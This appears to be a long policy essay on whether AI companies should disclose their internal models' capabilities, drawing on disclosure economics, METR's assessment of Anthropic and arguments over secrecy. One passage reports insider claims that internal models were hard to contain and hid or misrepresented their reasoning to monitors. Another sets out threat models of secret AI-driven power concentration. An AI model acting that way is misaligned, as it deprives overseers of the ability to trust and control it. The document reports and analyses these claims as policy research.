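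A proof is unusually strong evidence because mathematicians can check it without using the model or trusting the company. It shows that the capability exists, but not how capable the model is in general. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of solving any given open problem, and its developer tries it on 1,000 of them. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. The developer of a much stronger model could make the same announcement after trying only a few problems. To tell the two cases apart, readers need to know how many problems the model attempted.

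A model that solves hundreds of problems is unlikely to have done so by luck, but the number of attempts still matters. A model that solves 300 problems out of 400 is far more reliable than one that solves 300 out of 30,000. The human contribution matters too, since a mathematician may choose a promising problem, suggest an approach or discard bad attempts. It is also hard to estimate from a proof how well the model would break into a computer network.

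Google's Gemini 4 Carbon debuted in almost the opposite way. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that the model had taken first place on its index, nine points ahead of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Only selected users had access to Carbon, but readers had an outside measurement of its general level and could compare it with other models.

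More scores soon appeared in Anthropic's November comparison. Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%, but trailed it on FrontierSWE v2, by 61.2% to 69.9%. The comparison gave no cybersecurity score for Carbon, so a reader concerned about hacking would have learned little from it, even though the model ranked first on a general index.

### Stated reasons and inferred motives

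The best-supported motive for an early announcement is Anthropic's wish to warn defenders. The company stated this motive and acted consistently with it by giving partners the model, paying for much of their use, and reporting flaws so that developers could fix them. It also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which left defenders limited time to prepare.

When a company announces a record score or an olympiad medal, prestige is an easy motive to infer, but it is still an inference. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who see the company's warnings as marketing, and notes that Anthropic released a version of Mythos two months after calling the model too dangerous for the public. Epoch AI's findings count against the claim that the danger was only hype, but they don't rule out a marketing motive, since a company can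 benefit from publicizing a real danger.

The evidence on funding is weaker. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* reports that the June expansion came just after Anthropic announced plans to sell shares to the public. But AI companies raise money so often that almost any announcement will fall near a funding event. Recruitment is also plausible, because researchers want to work with the strongest models, but these cases offer no direct evidence about it.

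Companies also have reasons to wait, and one they cite is safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Safety is a reason to delay access to a model, but it does not explain withholding a score.

Companies also worry about what rivals could do with their models. Anthropic has said that competitors try to train their own models on Claude's answers, and it built Fable 5's safeguards partly to stop them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. That forecast is about releasing models, and a rival can learn far less from a benchmark score than from using the model.

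Fear of regulation became a more plausible motive for secrecy in June, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend its main new product three days after launch. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A company might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about a powerful model. Anthropic, however, responded publicly by promising the government more information, including early access to its most capable models so that officials could test them before a broad release.

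## What outsiders can infer when a company stays silent

When a company publishes no score for a model, it may have a poor result, no result, or a result so strong that the company would rather keep it from rivals and regulators. Economists have studied what outsiders should conclude from silence since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers of goods and managers of listed companies in mind. In their simplest models, companies withhold only bad news, so outsiders can infer from silence that the news is bad. That inference is much less useful when companies may also withhold very good news.

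### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. So any seller with apples does best to state the number, even if no law requires it.

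Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely and at first no company publishes. Outsiders value a silent company at the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The average of those still silent is then 25, so companies between 25 and 50 publish too, and so on down. Economists call this unravelling. In general, if outsiders value a silent company at S, companies with scores above S publish. Those still silent then average S/2, which matches the outsiders' valuation only when S is zero.

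Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The company knows its score, and outsiders know that it does.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Outsiders can check a published score, so lying doesn't pay.
- The company always wants outsiders to think its score is higher.
- Outsiders draw the skeptical conclusion from silence.
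- Outsiders can take in everything the company might publish.

Milgrom also worked out what happens without the last assumption. If the buyer can absorb only k results, the salesman can report the k best, and the buyer should assume that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a company has ten results drawn evenly from 0 to 100 and publishes the top three, typically about 91, 82 and 73. A reader who takes these as representative will put the company's average at 82. Assuming instead that the other seven lie somewhere below 73, and so average about 36, gives the correct overall average of 50.

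Milgrom's model is relevant to system cards, which may cover only some of the benchmarks a company has run. But the salesman in the model draws all his results from the same distribution, whereas benchmarks differ in difficulty and subject. A reader can infer little about a published coding score from a missing biology score.

### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the managers have any information. In a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith derives the threshold above which a company publishes in this case.

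Let p be the chance that a company has no result, and T the threshold. Silent companies are of two kinds. A share p of all companies has nothing to publish, and their expected score is 50. A share (1 − p) × T/100 has a score below T and hides it, and their average is T/2. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing T and being valued as a silent company, so:

T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × T/100]

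With p at 50%, this simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, which gives T = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41. Companies with scores below 41 can therefore hide among those with no result. About 71% of companies are silent, and seven in ten of those have no result.

A company can also hide a bad result because outsiders may think its test was inconclusive. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller with a bad result stays silent because a buyer can't tell whether the result was bad or the test failed to give an answer. Likewise, an AI company that doesn't report a benchmark score may have found too many broken tasks to trust it. Outsiders can sometimes tell later that a company was hiding something. In Kwon (1988), *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, managers respond to bad news from outside the company by revealing that things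 are less bad than investors feared. Investors can then infer that the managers had been withholding this information.

### When publishing is costly

In Robert Verrecchia's model of 1983, which Smith also sets out, everyone knows that the company has a result, but publishing it costs a fixed amount c. A company publishes only if its score minus c is more than outsiders' valuation of silence. With uniform scores, silent companies average T/2, so at the threshold:

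T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c

If publishing hurts a company as much as a 10-point drop in outsiders' estimate of its score, only companies scoring above 20 publish, and outsiders estimate a silent company's score at 10. A company with a score of 15 stays silent because publishing would raise that estimate by only 5 points, which is less than the 10-point loss. If the loss is 50 points or more, no company publishes.

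The cost of disclosure could be an auditor's fee or the harm from telling competitors something useful. Smith warns against treating this harm as constant, since it may depend on the news. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) lets the cost rise with the company's information advantage, which seems closer to the position of an AI company with a large secret lead.

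### An illustration with silence at both ends

Suppose publishing a very high score harms a company by alerting rivals and regulators. Everyone knows that each company has a score, and all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. Publishing a score above 80 does harm equivalent to losing 60 points, and publishing any other score does no harm. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Let S again be the value outsiders put on silence. A company with a score of 100 would be left with 40 after paying the cost, so if S is above 40, no company above 80 publishes. The silent companies are then those below S, which average S/2, and those between 80 and 100, which average 90:

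S = [S × S/2 + 20 × 90] / (S + 20)

This simplifies to S² + 40S − 3,600 = 0, so S is about 43, which is above 40 as required. Companies scoring between about 43 and 80 publish, while those scoring lower or higher stay silent. Outsiders value a silent company at about 43 even when its true score is 90. That value is right on average, but no silent company scores between 43 and 80, and nearly a third score above 80.

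Other outcomes are possible with the same numbers. If outsiders value silence at zero, a company with a score of 85 still comes out 25 points ahead by publishing, so everyone publishes. There is also an unstable equilibrium at about 26, where a small change in expectations would move the value of silence toward zero or 43. If outsiders start by drawing no conclusion from silence, they value it at 50, then end up at 43 as they adjust to what companies do. If the cost is more than 80 points, only the outcome at 43 remains.

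Economists have found the same pattern in fuller models. According to Smith, Wagenhofer (1990) studied a firm facing another party that could harm it and was more likely to do so after good news. In some equilibria, the firm disclosed only moderate values.

The illustration assumes that a high score provokes rivals, which may be wrong. Smith points out that news of one firm's technical progress can lead competitors to produce less, in which case the firm wants to publish it. A rival that sees a very high score might give up on a market, or it might conclude that a capability is within reach and worth paying for. Disclosure also does the firm little harm if rivals are already doing all they can. In a model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990), a monopolist reveals its information when a competitor will probably enter the market anyway. Even if a high score discourages rivals, the firm may worry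 that it will attract regulators' attention.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

An AI developer almost always has scores of some kind, and outsiders know that it has tested its public model. But they may not know whether it has a stronger one, as was the case with Mythos Preview until the leak. In this respect, a new AI model is more like a clinical trial than an earnings forecast. Smith doubts that a firm could know nothing about its own earnings, and suggests that clinical trials fit Dye's model better because their results arrive at unknown times.

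The assumption that outsiders can check a score is reasonable for public models but poor for internal ones. Grossman argues that buyers should treat a claim as silence if checking it is free and the seller won't guarantee it. That rule would be too strict for AI developers, because outsiders can't easily check an internal score and even an honest company could not easily guarantee one. Outsiders may discover an exaggerated score at release, but only if the company releases the model it tested, which OpenAI did not do with o3.

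Companies may also have reason to withhold a high score. Customers and investors reward high scores, but officials may respond to a high hacking score with restrictions. The inference outsiders can draw from silence therefore depends on the benchmark and the model. If a company launches a product without reporting its score on a popular coding benchmark, outsiders can reasonably guess that the model did poorly. They have much less reason to assume weakness if the company doesn't disclose how well an internal model can break into computer systems.

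People may not read silence as a sign of weakness, even when it is one. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act on what they were told. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. On average, they accurately predicted how receivers would act, and those who withheld more were responding to their predictions. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Outsiders following AI get little such feedback, because they rarely learn the scores that a company withheld.

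The field evidence is mixed and comes from other industries. The 2015 abstract of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* notes that businesses voluntarily disclose little about the quality of their products. Studies reviewed by Smith found that listed firms often redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or dates when investors question them. But managers also publish forecasts of poor earnings more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for candor, or they may fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. A wish to seem candid could also explain why Anthropic published a FrontierCode score lower than its previous model's.

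### What a fixed date changes

If every company had to test its best internal model on a named benchmark by 1 January and 1 July, but could still choose whether to publish the score, outsiders would know on those dates that a result existed. This would remove the uncertainty in Dye's model about whether the company has a result. When scores are uniformly distributed, the disclosure threshold in that model is T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p), where p is the chance that the company has no result.

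| Chance that the company has a result | Publishes above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* supports this with a richer model, in which the threshold falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. The table also shows that even a small loophole, a 1% chance of having no result, lets companies hide scores below 9. A reporting date without a duty to run the test would be a much larger loophole, because a company could avoid having a result by not testing.

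A fixed date also lets outsiders ask a precise question, such as "What was your top internal score on this benchmark on 1 January?" Grossman notes that when buyers care about a few specific facts, they can ask for them, and a refusal is informative. He warns that a general duty to disclose everything important can work badly because sellers who fear lawsuits release so much that buyers struggle to interpret it.

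Fixing the reporting date would also make the timing of a report uninformative. At present, rivals can infer from an unexpected announcement that something important has happened, even before they read the score. If every company reported in January, rivals would learn only from the report's contents. Companies might, however, hold back results they would otherwise have announced earlier. Smith cites a model in which a firm gains from waiting when other public news is on the way, though a reporting deadline differs somewhat from such news.

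A fixed reporting date does not remove the cost of publishing. Verrecchia's model already assumes that everyone knows the company has a result, so with a cost of 10, adding a date leaves the threshold at 20. The illustration with silence at both ends makes the same assumption, so a date alone would leave the scores above 80 hidden. Revealing them would require a duty to publish or a lower cost of publishing.

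A duty to publish would reveal the score of 90, but the strongest fifth of companies would each lose 60 points by publishing, an average of 12 across all companies. When publishing is voluntary and silence is worth 43, they avoid this loss, because only companies that can publish without one do so. Companies as a group would not gain a better reputation from the duty, since outsiders' estimates are right on average under either rule. Companies therefore have a reason to oppose it even if they have no weak scores to hide. But as Smith notes, when the loss comes from competitors learning something useful, other people may benefit from the disclosure, so society need not be worse off.

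## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

The further a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, the more outsiders miss when it doesn't disclose their results. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose internal models were ahead of its public ones by roughly two to three months of progress on average between February and September 2026. No comparable figures appear to be public for any other large developer.

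### Lag and capability gap

The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its public release. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the company's best internal and best public models on the same date. The gap can grow even if the lag stays the same.

Suppose a company's models gain one point a month on some index, and every model reaches the public three months after the staff get it. The public models are then three points behind the internal ones. If progress doubles to two points a month and the lag doesn't change, the gap grows to six points over the next three months. After the first month it is four points, because the lag covers two months at the old pace and one at the new. To keep the gap at three points, the company would have to halve its lag to six weeks.

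In general, the gap is whatever progress the company made during the lag. If r(s) is the rate of progress at time s, and L is the lag, then:

gap(t) = ∫ r(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t

This also makes "six months ahead" ambiguous, because a six-point lead is six months of progress at the old pace but only three at the new one.

The gap between internal and public models jumps when a company's staff get a new model and drops when the public gets one, so a figure for a single day depends heavily on which day is chosen.

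### Lags on record

| Model | Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Start of OpenAI's safety and alignment work on it | Public release, March 2023 | About 6 months |
| o3 | Announcement of its scores | Public release, April 2025 | 117 days |
| GPT-5 | METR's access for testing | Public release, August 2025 | At least 3 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | First use by staff | Announcement, April 2026 | 6 weeks |
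| Mythos 5.2 | METR's dated observations | Launch, November 2026 | At least 47 days |

These lags start and end at different events, so they don't form a trend. The figures for GPT-5 and Mythos 5.2 are minimums, because each model's developer had it before METR did. The six weeks for Mythos Preview end with its announcement rather than a public release.

The record also leaves out unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because they have no lag to enter in the table. If companies hold back their most capable models longest, the average of the known lags will be too short.

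Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, guessed in 2025 that internal models were three to nine months ahead of public ones. The known lags mostly fall in the lower half of his range or below it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at one company's internal models. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it needed scores for models the public had never seen.

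METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic therefore produced the scores, and METR analyzed them.

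METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale and assumes, in its simplest form, that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that a model needs results on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version, AECI, includes the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on Epoch AI's public index.

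Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 0.1. If a public model scores 50% on a benchmark, an internal model five points more capable will score about 62%. On an easier benchmark where the public model scores 95%, the internal model will score 97%. Saturated benchmarks therefore give little information about the gap, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR dated each internal model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. It then compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

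| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This is a weakness because whether progress has doubled depends partly on the spacing of the index's points.

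METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise in its scores look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals a poor basis for comparison.

The choice of baseline also matters, because a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would exaggerate the later speed-up. The field as a whole was not slow in those years. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

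Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and it is unclear how far these gains carry over to open-ended work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders were therefore missing a few months of progress and could also reasonably have got the trend wrong.

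### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but said it was substantially uncertain about this.

Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the number is not necessarily inconsistent with a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the unredacted report.)

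Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so labor must rise by a factor of four to nine (2² to 3²). Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and compute matter equally, and its closeness to 12 may be luck.

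### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and a table describing the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

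Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not have settled the matter either.

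An earlier case shows some of what redaction can hide. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

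### The gap in points and in months

METR's chart of AECI scores includes both public and internal models, so it can be used to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones. In a LessWrong post of 24 November 2026, *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated this gap for each day from late February, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got a model labeled Model 4. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 if the calculation allows for the period when Anthropic had suspended Fable 5. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

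Two rough checks support the figure. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend of its own models and Claude Opus 4.7, a public model released soon afterwards, 1.0 point above it. The trend rose slightly in between, so Opus 4.7 was a little under 4.8 points behind Mythos Preview.

The other check is the suspension, which lasted 19 of about 210 days. To raise the average gap by 0.4 points, it must have widened the gap by about 0.4 × 210 / 19, or 4.4 points, on those days. That is a plausible difference between Fable 5 and the older model that customers had to use instead.

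Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. Anthropic's trend line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 a month. Multiplying this rate by METR's estimates of the speed-up gives the following.

| Speed relative to the earlier trend | Points per month | A 5-point gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 4.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.59 | 3.2 |
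| 1.5 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 1.9 | 2.15 | 2.3 |
| 2.8 | 3.17 | 1.6 |

Based on METR's main estimate, the public models were about 2.3 months behind the internal ones. Brinton's other averages put the gap at 2.1 and 2.5 months. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, Anthropic would have needed more than four months to gain the same five points.

The conversion assumes that progress was steady, that Anthropic did not rescale the index between drawing its trend line and giving METR the scores, and that the trend line matches METR's baseline. The line may be slightly too steep because it includes Opus 4.6, which came out after October 2025. If so, the lag would be somewhat longer than 70 days.

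The average also doesn't show how large the gap can get. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its best public model was Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 lay on the trend line, the gap that day was at least seven points.

Measurement error also makes it hard to estimate the gap between internal and public models. On Epoch AI's public index, the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the uncertainty about a single model can exceed the gap. Averaging over several models helps, but not if Anthropic's benchmarks share a bias.

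Insiders' lead may be larger than five points. The chart dates models by when most employees could use them, so it misses any lead held by a smaller group. Employees can also use far more computing power on a problem than a customer would. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference at something like 10,000 times, though he didn't show a calculation. But customers can also use other companies' models. If a rival's public model was better than Anthropic's at any point, the public was less far behind than Brinton's figure implies.

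This analysis can't be repeated for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, because none of them appears to have published dated scores for a series of internal models. METR's tests don't supply these scores, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covered only public models. For OpenAI, the evidence is unnamed employees' statements to reporters and mathematical results from unreleased models, and neither can be converted into index points. Applying Anthropic's 2.3 months to the other companies would be a mistake.

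### Will the gap widen?

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Patel, a podcaster who wants companies to release each model before using it to build the next, starts from the arithmetic above, that the same lag covers more progress when progress is faster.

Patel also expects the lag to grow. To release a model, engineers have to build safeguards and user interfaces, secure the model on partners' cloud services, and train it for tasks such as designing slides. None of this helps the company's own research, so a company racing to automate AI research may decide to keep its people on that instead. It may also fear a backlash if each new release threatens more office jobs, whereas outsiders wouldn't notice the same model being used internally. A company also has less to gain from a release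 if it believes that reaching superintelligence first will earn far more than selling today's models.

Safety concerns push in the same direction, as in the debate that Mills described inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

Commercial pressure is the main reason for companies to release their best models. Computing for research is expensive, and selling models helps pay for it. A company that keeps its best model to itself also risks losing customers to a rival that releases its own. Patel's argument about money is strongest for a company with a long lead and enough funding to forgo sales. When several companies are close together, those behind the leader still have strong reasons to release, and their public models limit how far the public can fall behind. Some of the release work should also take less effort with practice, since a company can adapt one model's safeguards for the next.

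The recorded lags do not yet support either side. The lag between Mythos 5.2 and its public version was at least 47 days, compared with the 105 days the public waited for the first Mythos-class model. The true lag for Mythos 5.2 may be longer than 47 days, and two cases are too few to show a trend.

The capability gap is easier to forecast than the lag, because it will widen unless companies release models faster as their research speeds up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If Anthropic went from 1.9 to three times its earlier pace and its lag stayed at 2.3 months, its average gap would grow from five points to about eight. To keep the gap at five points, it would have to cut the lag to about six weeks.

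## Arguments for and against making internal capability public

If internal models keep improving faster than public ones, outsiders will know less and less about what AI can do unless the companies tell them. Supporters of disclosure want governments and network defenders to have time to prepare, and more people to judge the dangers. They also fear that a company could automate its research in secret and gain power that nobody can check. Opponents mainly worry that published scores would help rivals or push them to move faster. How much a rival could learn depends on whether the company publishes only a score or also explains how it got it.

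### Time to prepare

Lawmakers can't write sensible rules for a technology without knowing what it can do. The most advanced AI research happens inside a few companies that rarely publish it, so lawmakers will make avoidable mistakes unless those companies disclose their models' capabilities. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made this argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that a poorly informed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, likewise expect policymakers to design better-targeted rules if companies report safety-critical information. OpenAI, one of the companies that would have to disclose, also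 describes visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving as a requirement for effective governance in *A blueprint for a federal framework*.

People who defend computer networks also need time to fix flaws before attackers get equally capable models. If rivals were 6 to 12 months behind Mythos Preview, as Anthropic expected, the six weeks before its announcement were between a tenth and a fifth of the time defenders could have had.

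The best reply is that a score alone gives defenders and lawmakers little help. Anthropic helped defenders in April by giving them the model and reporting specific flaws. A hospital's security team can't fix anything just by learning that a model scored 80% on a hacking benchmark, though it might use the score to justify replacing old software sooner. Lawmakers may conclude from a score that they need to act but still have little idea what to do, and they could also receive the score confidentially.

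### Who judges the danger

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy is unsafe because too few people would be checking the models. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the leaders of the first AGI project to keep it secret for months because they will fear a public backlash, faster work by competitors and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be working out whether the models could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. A model can acquire goals its developers did not intend, and some of those goals would lead it to hide them. Kokotajlo thinks a small group in a hurry would probably miss such goals.

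He doesn't think briefing the government would solve the problem. Even company leaders with bad intentions would want the president on their side, because an employee who then went public would look like a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each might leak.

Kokotajlo compares secret AI development with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and others calculated that it was safe. The example partly supports secrecy, because a small secret group got the right answer. But the physicists could calculate from well-understood laws, whereas AI developers can't yet reliably predict or measure the goals that a model acquires in training.

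METR's experience gives some direct evidence that a closed group misses things. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR collected confidential information from four companies, and for months only a small team inside METR could discuss all of it. A METR staff member writes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on Planned Obsolescence, that many new considerations came up once a wider range of peers could join the discussion.

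Anonymous testimony suggests that insiders disagree about the danger and that some distrust their executives. The unnamed sources in Mills's November Axios report said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to the sources, researchers have found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some models have hidden their reasoning or shown a misleading version of it to the people monitoring them. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

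OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to increase security. Outsiders can't check the employees' accounts, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, with more than two dozen sources, the fears are probably not limited to one or two people. Benchmark scores would not show whether these fears are justified, because the sources mainly fear that the companies can't control the models, which tests of hacking or programming skill don't measure.

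Kokotajlo's argument has the same weakness when it is used to support publishing scores. He predicts that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to bear on the problem, but he assumes that companies would also publish their safety arguments and let at least ten thousand outside researchers use their internal models. Researchers who had only a score would know there was something to study but would have no way to study it.

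### Unseen progress and unmatched power

The argument about power has more steps. Stix and colleagues set it out roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will become able to do most AI research.
2. A company that uses them this way will get better systems, which will speed up the research further.
3. Better software alone could drive this process, without the new data centers that outsiders might notice.
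4. A large enough lead would give the company, or a few people inside it, abilities in persuasion, cyberattack and military planning that rival those of states.
5. A company could therefore become powerful enough to threaten an elected government before anyone outside knew.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If AI researchers raised that factor to nine, the company would make a normal year's progress in half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling in the sense METR uses, because the company makes two years' progress in one. Tripling the rate in METR's sense would take a factor of 27, which would give a normal year's progress every four months.

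Cotra calculates that for a company's overall progress to double in speed, its algorithms must improve at least twice as fast. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic may therefore already have reached the pace that Stix and colleagues imagined in 2025, though not the further acceleration they feared would follow.

Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for well-meaning people to build AGI first. He now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse their position. For example, leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI systems how to avoid it.

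Skeptics can answer that a secret of this size would be hard to keep. The company would need investors' money, employees might talk, and foreign intelligence services would be looking. But if AI did most of the work, fewer people would know enough to leak. The company could also keep earning money from weaker products. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarizes an interview in which Cotra points to the *AI 2027* scenario, where the leading company releases products only slightly better than its competitors' and keeps its most capable systems secret.

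A harder objection is that publishing a score reveals power without limiting it, and leaders who wanted to seize control could report false scores. A duty to report would at least force them to lie, and the staff who ran the tests would know they had lied. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers can report only what they can measure, and that very fast progress could saturate benchmarks before anyone replaced them.

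Stix and colleagues want companies to share information about internal capabilities with selected people, including cleared staff and relevant government agencies, but they do not ask for publication either. The case for public scores also depends on the claim that officials would be too few, too slow or too close to the company to act alone. Kokotajlo believes this, but readers who trust their government more than he does can accept most of the argument about power and still prefer confidential reports.

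### What a rival learns from a score

A company can reveal what its model can do without publishing the research behind it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* separates openness about capabilities from openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques and goals. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes finer distinctions, based on who should see algorithmic secrets, data centers, experiments and training runs, and how soon. Ball and Kokotajlo want companies to disclose only that a model has reached a capability, not how they achieved it.

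| What the company discloses | What a rival gains |
|---|---|
| The score alone | Knowledge that the result is possible, and a rough idea of the distance between the two companies |
| The computing budget for the test | An idea of what the result costs, and of whether more computing would improve it |
| The training method | Instructions for building a similar model |
| Access to the model | Detailed knowledge of its strengths, and answers to use as training data |
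| The model's weights | The model itself |

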